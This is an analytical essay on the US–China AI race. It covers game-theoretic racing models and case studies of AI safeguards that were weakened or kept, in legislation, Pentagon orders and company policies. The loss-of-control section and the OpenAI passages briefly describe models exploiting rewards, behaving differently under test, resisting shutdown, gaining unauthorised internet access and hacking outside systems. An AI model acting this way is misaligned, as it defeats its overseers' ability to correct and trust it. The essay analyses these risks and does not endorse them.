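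American officials have described the choice in similar terms. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's worry that if America paused for safety, people could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said of military AI that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Vance's remark implies a very low *v*, and the game predicts that someone who believes this will reach Hegseth's conclusion. Both could still be right, because *v* really is low if a Chinese lead would bring lasting subjugation. But exaggerating the harm gives people a reason to accept more risk.

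Developers and states can also race by mistake. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Other cities' hurry doesn't show that pulling in a horse is wise, just as the speed of AI companies doesn't show that moving fast is in their interest, let alone anyone else's.

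### When rivals can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause AI development at any time. A safety threshold, representing how capable an AI people can handle, rises at a steady rate. If the leading firm goes above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

When that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is moderate, the firms may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, only keeping to a safe pace is stable. Self-interest can therefore lead firms to hold back without government intervention, but only if they recognise a serious danger to themselves.

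Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms are less likely to hold back if they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong's model finds ignorance safest, but its teams can use information only to see how close a rival is, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to respond to cheating. Openness about capabilities is therefore more useful when developers are already holding back to some degree.

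*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a model of two countries, one of them ahead. Each can pause, or race to superintelligence and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the prize, both pause out of self-interest. If the countries are nearly level and fear each other's victory more than catastrophe, both race. In a third case, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. In a fourth, the country ahead is cautious and pauses while the one behind races to catch up.

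The fourth case, in which a pause is rational for one country but not for its rival, is the one American officials worry about. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive to both countries. The 15% figure is only a rough guess based on surveys of researchers' opinions.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing to move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model estimates that they would take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set their research pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would take an estimated 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

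Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so neither figure is a measurement. The more useful finding is that companies go too fast both because they want to win and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. On average, competition to win explains 65% of the difference in risk when the starting danger is 75%, but 44% when it is 25%. Reducing rivalry would help in either case but wouldn't solve the whole problem.

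### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, sets out three ways a race to superintelligence could end badly for the United States. The first is that it could lose the race. At most one country can win, and an American emergency programme might provoke a Chinese effort that would not otherwise have happened. China is well behind in compute, which makes an American loss less likely in the near term, but its manufacturing and electricity would help it in a longer contest.

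#### War

The second risk is preventive war, in which a country attacks because it expects to be weaker later. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, they might think it safer to destroy American data centres than to wait. American leaders might reason the same way about China. The belief that second place would be intolerable makes attacking look sensible, just as it makes rushing look sensible in the two-player game.

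Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either country would attack the other's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to stop the programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But American leaders risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. An attack would be most likely if one country could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan increases the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and the two countries already disagree about its status.

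Some people want to use the threat of attack to prevent a race. In 2025, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had warned about Chinese competition, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks described a system of "mutually assured AI malfunction". Any country that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly and, as a last resort, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in this because it might buy time, but they point out that if data centres became very hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left. A country might then bomb a data centre because of a mistaken report about what was inside it.

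AI could also leave leaders with less time to think. If weapons and cyberattacks work faster than people can respond, generals will want to let machines make more decisions. A telephone hotline would help little in a crisis that lasts a few minutes. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and think automation might appeal most to a country that is losing ground. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could overestimate its own strength and go to war expecting to win.

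Some of this would happen even without a race to superintelligence, because armies want faster weapons. Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. A race would make the problem worse by leaving less time to negotiate limits and test the systems. AI might also help in a crisis by giving leaders better information, but they would need time to learn when to trust it.

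#### Loss of control

The third risk is that people lose control of the AI and nobody wins. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, and capable models sometimes earn the reward in ways nobody intended. Developers also learn little from the reward about why a model behaves well. Models can often detect tests, so one that behaves well in testing may not do so in use. A superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could resist correction, because being shut down would stop it from achieving almost any goal.

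How likely this is remains very uncertain. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That shows serious concern among experts, but opinion is weak evidence about a technology that doesn't exist yet. The argument about urgency depends less on the size of the risk than on whether haste increases it. That seems likely, because haste leaves less time to find and fix faults.

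Unreliable military AI can do a lot of damage even if it never escapes control. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that people are using a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety standards for military AI, and that this could weaken American forces. A targeting system that fails unpredictably, or that an enemy can manipulate, may be worse than having none.

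They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later developed methods for judging the risks of nuclear power. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr suggested an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year. He thought experts should measure risks, while the public and its representatives decided which to accept. His example shows that rivalry with another country doesn't automatically force people to give up strict standards, although power stations are an easier case than weapons because nobody has to build one before the enemy does.

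### Why speed leaves less time for safety work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing to AGI would be a bad idea even for the likely winner. They reach this conclusion while accepting most of what supporters of racing believe: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and that rivals are likely to race.

Solving alignment would remove only one of the dangers of advanced AI. Someone could deliberately use a perfectly obedient AI to seize power. Other countries could start a preventive war, a series of rapid disruptions could overwhelm governments, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions that they lost control of society. Laws, treaties and institutions would have to deal with much of this, and speeding up AI development doesn't make them work faster.

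Racing also leaves less time for technical safety research. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one arrives. Much of their work is testing whether a model is dangerous, which achieves little if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping when tests show that it is.

Supporters of racing reply that safety research depends on having better models, because researchers need advanced systems to study and can use them to help with the research. This is partly right, and it gives reason to doubt that a very early pause would achieve much. But it doesn't show that researchers benefit from having less time with each model. Putting more resources into safety doesn't fully substitute for time either. In Gan's model, making every company devote 25% of its compute to safety, five times the starting level,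 cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use invented payoffs to account for both these dangers and the doubts about a decisive advantage. Because of the dangers, they lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, but racing is still the better choice for each country. Only the doubts about a decisive advantage change that. They then turn the game into a stag hunt by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would bring its own benefits.

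The sequence shows that danger alone may not stop a race. Its last step is the weakest because it assumes cooperation is feasible, which is much of what the argument's opponents dispute.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

People who want the United States to stay well ahead often argue that a lead makes it safer. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could give up part of that lead to work on alignment at the most dangerous stage. A country with a rival just behind it can't do this.

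The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this when all competitors know each other's capabilities. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by its enmity. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can be completely safe if its enmity is 0.3, but its safety level falls to 50% if its enmity is 0.6 and to 30% if its enmity is 1. The more a country fears its rival, the larger the lead it needs to be equally careful. Someone who calls for a bigger lead by describing China as a mortal threat may therefore cancel out some of the lead's benefit.

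A leader also has to be willing to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader pauses if the danger is great enough, though it may first go somewhat past the safe level. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would pause, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also think Aschenbrenner underestimates the chances that China would attack before the United States could use its lead and that an American monopoly would help a would-be dictator at home.

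Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much a lead could help. If the three companies halved the share of compute they use to make AI more capable, from 50% to 25%, they would finish in about 22 months instead of 18. The delay would be only four months because they would have more chips by the later stages. American companies could accept that delay and still be ahead of a rival that was seven months behind. But Gan's estimate of the benefit of each month implies that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 65% at best. The common rule takes 51 months longer than racing, which is more than twice the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

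Those results depend on Gan's assumptions, and a short delay could be worth much more if researchers were close to solving a particular problem. Competition between American companies also makes it harder to use the national lead for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic are both far ahead of China but close to each other, so neither can slow down without worrying about the other. The lead gives them more time for safety work only if all the leading American companies slow down together.

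If American companies speed up to gain a lead over China, they use up some of the time that the lead was supposed to provide. Protecting laboratories from spies or restricting China's access to chips could lengthen the lead without making American companies go faster. Chip controls may still increase Chinese hostility, but they fit the safety argument for a lead much better than skipping tests does.

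### Whether the more careful developer should go first

Another reply is that if someone is going to build dangerous AI, it should be the developer most likely to do it safely. In the January 2026 essay that Semafor summarised, Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

Rushing can make sense even for a company that doesn't care who wins. Suppose a careful company's AI is safe 90% of the time when rushed, and a careless company's is safe 70% of the time. If only the careless company rushes, it wins, and the chance of a safe result is 70%. If both rush and each is equally likely to win, the chance is 80%, so the careful company makes a safe result more likely by joining the race.

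The argument for joining the race holds only if the careless company would rush regardless. If it would have been careful provided the other company was too, the chance of a safe result could have been 100%. The careful company must also stay careful. If it has to cut corners and its AI is then safe only 75% of the time, joining the race raises the overall chance of a safe result from 70% to just 72.5%.

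A bigger problem is that almost any developer can believe it is the careful one. Fear of how others would handle advanced AI helped inspire the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how Elon Musk later presented his own company, xAI, as a necessary correction to OpenAI and Google. The founders may have been sincere, but each new company added a competitor, which usually increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Countries can also believe they are the careful ones. American officials may be right that their companies are more careful than China's, but they need evidence from tests and safety practices, because AI developed in a democracy isn't necessarily safe.

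### What happens if one side slows down

The hardest objection to answer is that slowing down alone may let someone less careful win. In the two-player game, this objection holds for any *v* below 1. Once one player has decided to rush, the chance of disaster is 20% whatever the other does, so the other might as well try to win.

But that result depends on assuming that a second hasty player adds no danger. Suppose instead that either player's AI could cause a disaster, even if it came second. The chance that both hasty AIs are safe is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. When *v* is 0.8, a player whose rival rushes gets about 0.58 by rushing too and 0.64 by taking care, so slowing down alone is the better choice. When *v* is 0.2, rushing is still better, by 0.38 to 0.16. The reply is therefore strong if the rival's victory would be terrible or if a second hasty developer adds little risk, and weak otherwise.

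It also treats the rival's decision as fixed. Gan finds that when one company slows to the pace a common rule would set, its competitors slow partway to that pace. This reduces total risk, though by much less than if the rule applied to everyone. Chinese companies that rely on following American ones might slow down more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, since racing makes the rival more likely to race.

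A country can make a race safer without slowing down if it gives away safety research. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing ways to align AI could help in a similar way, as long as the research didn't also make the rival's models much more capable.

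Sharing safety research could also increase the risk of disaster. Suppose it makes a hasty AI safe 95% of the time rather than 80%. If *v* is 0.2 and both players were going to rush anyway, the chance of disaster falls from 20% to 5%. But if *v* is 0.8 and both had been taking care, rushing against a careful rival is now worth 0.95, more than the 0.9 from mutual care, so both rush and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 5%. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that firms race when the risk is low. Safety research is still worth sharing when a race is already under way, but it works best alongside limits that everyone has to follow.

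Leaders of American AI companies have begun asking for such limits. In June 2026, Amodei proposed binding tests for frontier models, like those aircraft must pass before they can fly. In September he called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead. That risk is a good reason to write the rules carefully, but a rule for every American developer would solve a problem that none of them can solve alone. The rule wouldn't bind China. Without an agreement, how far the United States could safely slow down would depend on the size of its lead and on how Chinese companies responded.

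## Which safeguards have been weakened or kept in the name of competition

American officials often mention China when they remove or delay AI safeguards, but competition with China has rarely been their only reason. In the clearest case, President Trump postponed an executive order on AI safety in May 2026 because he thought it might threaten the American lead. He signed a milder version 12 days later. Meanwhile, Congress has repeatedly failed to override state AI laws, and OpenAI has twice paused some of its work for safety reasons while it was among the leading AI companies.

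It is hard to tell how much the argument about China contributed to each decision. The best evidence is what decision-makers said at the time, especially if they had been about to do the opposite. A lobbyist's advertisement is weaker evidence because it shows only that someone hoped the argument would work.

### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of powerful AI models, despite Andreessen Horowitz's warning that it would help China. Transformer quotes an earlier essay against AI safety regulation in which the firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". The firm invests in AI companies, so it had a financial reason to oppose the bill.

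California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, objecting to its design. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He signed it even though DeepSeek's R1 had come out in between and made China look like a stronger competitor, so fear of China probably didn't decide the earlier veto. But SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, and the campaign against SB 1047 may have contributed to that.

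### Biden's reporting rule

President Biden's order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required companies to tell the government when they were training exceptionally large models and to share the results of their safety tests. Biden based this safeguard on the Defense Production Act, a law that people associate with emergency mobilisation.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Days later, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, his administration described the order's requirements as "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. DeepSeek's success, which David Sacks argued justified the repeal, can't explain the decision because DeepSeek released R1 the same day Trump revoked the order. The Republican platform had already promised the repeal in July 2024, on the grounds that the order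 hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Competition was part of the administration's thinking, but Trump would probably have revoked the order anyway.

The repeal ended a legal duty but not government testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the Commerce Department later signed agreements with leading developers to test their models before release. The main loss is that a company can now decline to take part.

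### Attempts to override state laws

Preemption is federal law overriding state law. The Trump administration and its allies have tried to use it against state AI laws in several ways:

| When | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The House passed it, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it |
| Late 2025 | A second attempt to add preemption to an unrelated bill | Failed |
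| December 2025 | Trump's executive order against "onerous" state laws | Lawsuits and threats to funding, but no repeal of any state law |
| March 2026 | A White House outline for a federal law | No law by late November |
| June 2026 | A bipartisan draft that would freeze state rules on AI development for three years and add federal safety rules | One sponsor is rewriting the bill that followed |
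| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposal to treat some state laws as already preempted | Still a proposal in late November |

Supporters of the moratorium often cited competition with China. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements warning that China could get the upper hand. The Senate's vote to remove the moratorium is strong evidence that this argument has limits, because many of the senators who voted for removal also said that America had to stay ahead of China. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, credits Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, with the amendment that removed it.

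In his December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. He didn't name China. He also gave reasons that would apply without any foreign rival: 50 sets of rules are hard for start-ups to follow, some state laws reach beyond state borders, and a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might make AI models give false answers.

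A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered worst. States with laws on that list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. According to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the task force started work in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's list and two other parts of the plan had stalled by the spring.

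#### Colorado gives way

Colorado is the best example of a state weakening its rules under federal pressure. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's 2024 AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns against preemption, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

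The lawsuit probably contributed, but Polis had voiced reservations about the original law when he signed it, and the state had already delayed it once. Colorado's law covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and repealing such a rule does very little to help an American company build a better model than DeepSeek's.

#### Whether a patchwork slows companies down

The White House's March 2026 outline targeted frontier safety rules more directly. States could keep enforcing general laws on fraud and child protection, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). That would rule out laws like SB 1047, since requiring developers to test a model before release regulates development. Sacks said a patchwork of state rules could "jeopardize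 America's lead in the AI race", according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

A patchwork of state laws can cause real problems. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, points out that some laws require websites to check users' ages while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it. But this conflict concerns online services, and the cost falls most heavily on small businesses. Frontier safety laws mostly apply to a few very large companies, which can afford to write one safety plan that satisfies the strictest state. The patchwork argument is therefore much stronger for preempting state consumer rules than for preempting the safeguards that matter most in a race to build powerful AI.

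Preemption could also leave the country with stricter AI rules than it had before. The bipartisan draft of June 2026 would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, but it would also have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that companies could have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, still objects to the freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

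The draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, later introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but Obernolte has not yet agreed. Her version's prospects improved when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November.

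The argument about China has slowed some state AI laws, but states have kept passing them. New York and California both regulate frontier models, and Connecticut's legislature passed a bipartisan AI bill in May 2026. Even Republican-led Texas bans developing AI that encourages suicide or crime.

### The Pentagon's wartime approach

In a memo to senior military leaders on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is Trump's name for the Pentagon. Arbel and Tokson quote the phrase with "between humans and AI" added in brackets. Hegseth may have meant that, but he didn't define "alignment", and elsewhere in the memo he used "aligned" in the ordinary sense of plans that agree with each other. So the phrase alone is uncertain evidence that he was willing to use AI with the wrong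 goals.

His orders are better evidence. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He wanted the military to be able to use the newest models within 30 days of public release. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. The department's main rule on autonomous weapons is a directive rather than a statute, so the board could in principle waive parts of it.

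Allowing exemptions from normal rules on the grounds of urgency is a crisis footing in the strict sense. Hegseth gave competition as his main reason, writing that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He referred to adversaries rather than China, though China is the obvious one. The evidence that competition motivated him is strong. The evidence of harm is much weaker without a record of what the board has waived, because some of the barriers may have been pointless paperwork and others may have protected soldiers from unreliable software.

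#### Anthropic's limits on military use

Hegseth also ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts within 180 days. A supplier that accepted this language could not forbid lawful uses. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

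Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and a parallel designation under a different law. In August a federal court in California found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

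Competition with China was a smaller factor in this dispute than in Hegseth's orders about speed. He demanded "any lawful use" in a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism", where he also attacked diversity programmes and "ideological" AI. It is also reasonable to argue that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use a weapon. But laws change slowly, so a contract that allows every lawful use could allow something Congress has not yet considered.

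### The order Trump postponed

After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, officials began to consider checking the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. The White House's draft order was much milder. It let developers choose whether to give the government early access to a model to find security flaws, and it ruled out any mandatory licence.

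Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". Trump thought the order "could have been a blocker", according to *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

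Of these cases, this one has the best evidence that competition with China changed a decision, because Trump had been about to sign and gave the reason himself that day. There were other influences too. Sacks, who had recently left his White House job, called Trump that morning to warn that voluntary review could turn into compulsory licensing and help China catch up. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also lobbied against the order. Someone familiar with the decision told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump was also resisting pressure from his own supporters, since Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had just asked him to make testing mandatory.

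#### What the delay changed

Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It kept the voluntary framework, the ban on mandatory licensing, and the main measures to protect government computers and help companies patch software flaws.

The main change was in how long the government could examine a model. Frazier and Rozenshtein say the draft set a 90-day period before release. The signed order allows up to 30 days, ending when the developer shares its model with other trusted partners. That may be some time before the public gets it, so the whole process could take longer than 30 days.

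Review would probably have little effect on the American technical lead, although American companies could lose customers. It delays the sale of a finished model, but the developer can keep working on the next one. Chinese companies that copy American models through distillation would also have to wait longer for public access. If every day of review did shorten the lead of about six and a half months by a day, the original 90-day plan would have removed nearly half of it, and the new plan about 15%.

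Voluntary review puts the most cautious companies at a disadvantage, because they release their models later than American rivals that refuse to take part. Compulsory review would remove that disadvantage, but Sacks wanted to prevent it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, and government testers might not be able to keep up.

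#### The September accord

On 29 September, after a series of AI safety failures, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of protection: controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to review the results.

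Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Both reactions make sense, because the companies promised more than the law required but can break those promises without paying a fine. A voluntary accord may also reduce the pressure for a binding law, although the text leaves room for later laws or regulations.

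Trump has also continued to treat AI safety as each country's own responsibility. A few days after the accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down joint work despite progress at his summit with Xi.

### Promises that companies have changed

Google promised in 2018 not to use AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, when two of its senior leaders, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that "democracies should lead" in a global competition over AI. They connected the change to foreign rivals, though they may have had other reasons. The promise had kept Google out of some military work, so the company stood to gain from dropping it.

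In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. It had previously committed to stop training more capable models if its safeguards couldn't keep up. The new version replaced that commitment with published safety goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe. It also noted that government policy had moved towards prioritizing competitiveness.

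Anthropic's explanation is strong evidence that competition weakened a safeguard. But the company was worried about rival developers in general, and its closest rivals are American. The United States could have removed much of that pressure with a rule that applied to all American companies. Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay development if it was in the lead and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. This is roughly what supporters of a large American lead hope a leader would do.

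### Safeguards that competition did not stop

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best evidence that a race does not force every leading developer to keep going. Axios reported in August that the company would stop some reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding good results) for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

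The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or roughly an eighth of the American lead over China. OpenAI didn't visibly lose its place near the top of Epoch AI's index as a result. But both were short, and the second came only after something had gone wrong, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would stop for six months because of a danger that hadn't yet appeared.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes new rules that followed. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also argue from evidence that a model is safe. A model must be reviewed before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. These are substantial changes, but the company could reverse them, as Anthropic reversed its promise to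 stop.

Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This fits the theory that competition makes developers careless, but it doesn't show that the executives were thinking about China. Sam Altman has since said that OpenAI will delay selling its shares to the public until it can "make confident safety decisions".

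The federal government has also used some of its existing powers. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, and was asking about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios later reported that the commission wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives.

The FTC can act against companies that deceive customers about safety, which gives them a reason to keep their public promises. It has no general power to make them test models before release. Its investigation may also be partly political, since the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, though that wouldn't explain why the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI. The leading American companies' importance to competition with China hasn't protected them from investigation. The FTC has also proposed treating some state AI laws as preempted,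 so its policy is hard to describe as simply for or against regulation.

### China's binding rules

Chinese AI companies are already regulated, though people who warn that regulation would hand the race to China often overlook this. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow strict content rules. They must also register their algorithms, and many need a security assessment before launch. The government enforces political limits that no American company faces at home. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI all became leading developers under this system.

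Chinese companies' success shows that a country can stay close to the frontier under binding rules. The companies might have been closer still without the rules, though a shortage of chips is probably a much bigger obstacle. The rules also cover services for the public rather than research, so a laboratory can train a model first and deal with the censors later. A rule that stopped training until a model passed a safety test could slow a company much more.

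China has also softened rules to help its companies. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the government dropped a licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy from the draft of its 2023 rules. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's fairly lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage. American officials are therefore right that Beijing considers competition when it regulates. But Beijing removed the most burdensome parts of its rules and kept the rest, which Congress could also do.

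### Abiri's case against the "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, makes the fullest argument that weaker rules would damage national security. He uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that, for national security, each month gained outweighs any danger oversight could prevent. He thinks it depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow companies enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than rushing takes away.

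Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead includes scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. This exaggerates how far China caught up, because the best models were approaching the highest possible score and had little room left to differ. But better measurements since then are consistent with his conclusion that leads last for months rather than decades.

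On the second assumption, he argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. He cites research on environmental regulation, which generally finds small effects on competitiveness and sometimes finds more innovation. This is useful evidence that regulation isn't always a handicap, but it may apply less to AI, because a car factory doesn't face a rival that could catch up in six months. The burden also depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan takes some staff time, while waiting 90 days for government approval could seriously hurt a company's sales.

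Abiri's third argument, which gives the article its title, is that if the United States drops its safeguards to go faster, and China does the same for fear of falling behind, neither gains much of a lead and both end up with less secure models. Criminals can use a badly protected model from either country to attack the other's banks or hospitals. Abiri expects the danger to grow over time, from hacking and propaganda to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

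The best argument against American safeguards is that they bind only American companies. If a Chinese company publishes an equally dangerous model six months later, anyone who wanted to misuse the American model can download the Chinese one instead. The American rule then gives six months of protection and perhaps loses an American company some customers. A rule that seriously slowed research could also let China take the lead without making Chinese models any safer.

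This reply is a strong argument against rules that would hold back American models for a long time, but many safeguards work regardless of who built the model. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to produce a dangerous virus whether the customer got the design from Claude or Kimi. Hospitals can patch their software before either country's hackers find the flaw. Tighter security at American laboratories makes it harder for China to steal their models, so it protects the American lead as well as the public. Six months of protection is also worth having if defenders use the time to fix what the next model could attack.

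## What earlier technology alarms got right and wrong

Americans have feared losing a technological lead to a rival several times since 1940. Fears about German atomic bombs and Soviet missiles were badly exaggerated, while the fear of Japanese chipmakers was justified. In solar panels, mobile network equipment and small drones, the United States lost ground, and there was little alarm until late in the process. Historians know how these cases turned out, so they can ask what a careful official could have worked out at the time. The cases can't show how often alarms are right, because people mostly remember the dramatic cases.

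### The German bomb and the Soviet one

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so the founders of the American bomb project had good reason to fear that Hitler would get a bomb first. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the Alsos Mission* records that for most of the war the project's leaders "firmly believed" they were racing Germany. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial programme. At the end of 1942, the Americans hadn't finished any of their large plants.

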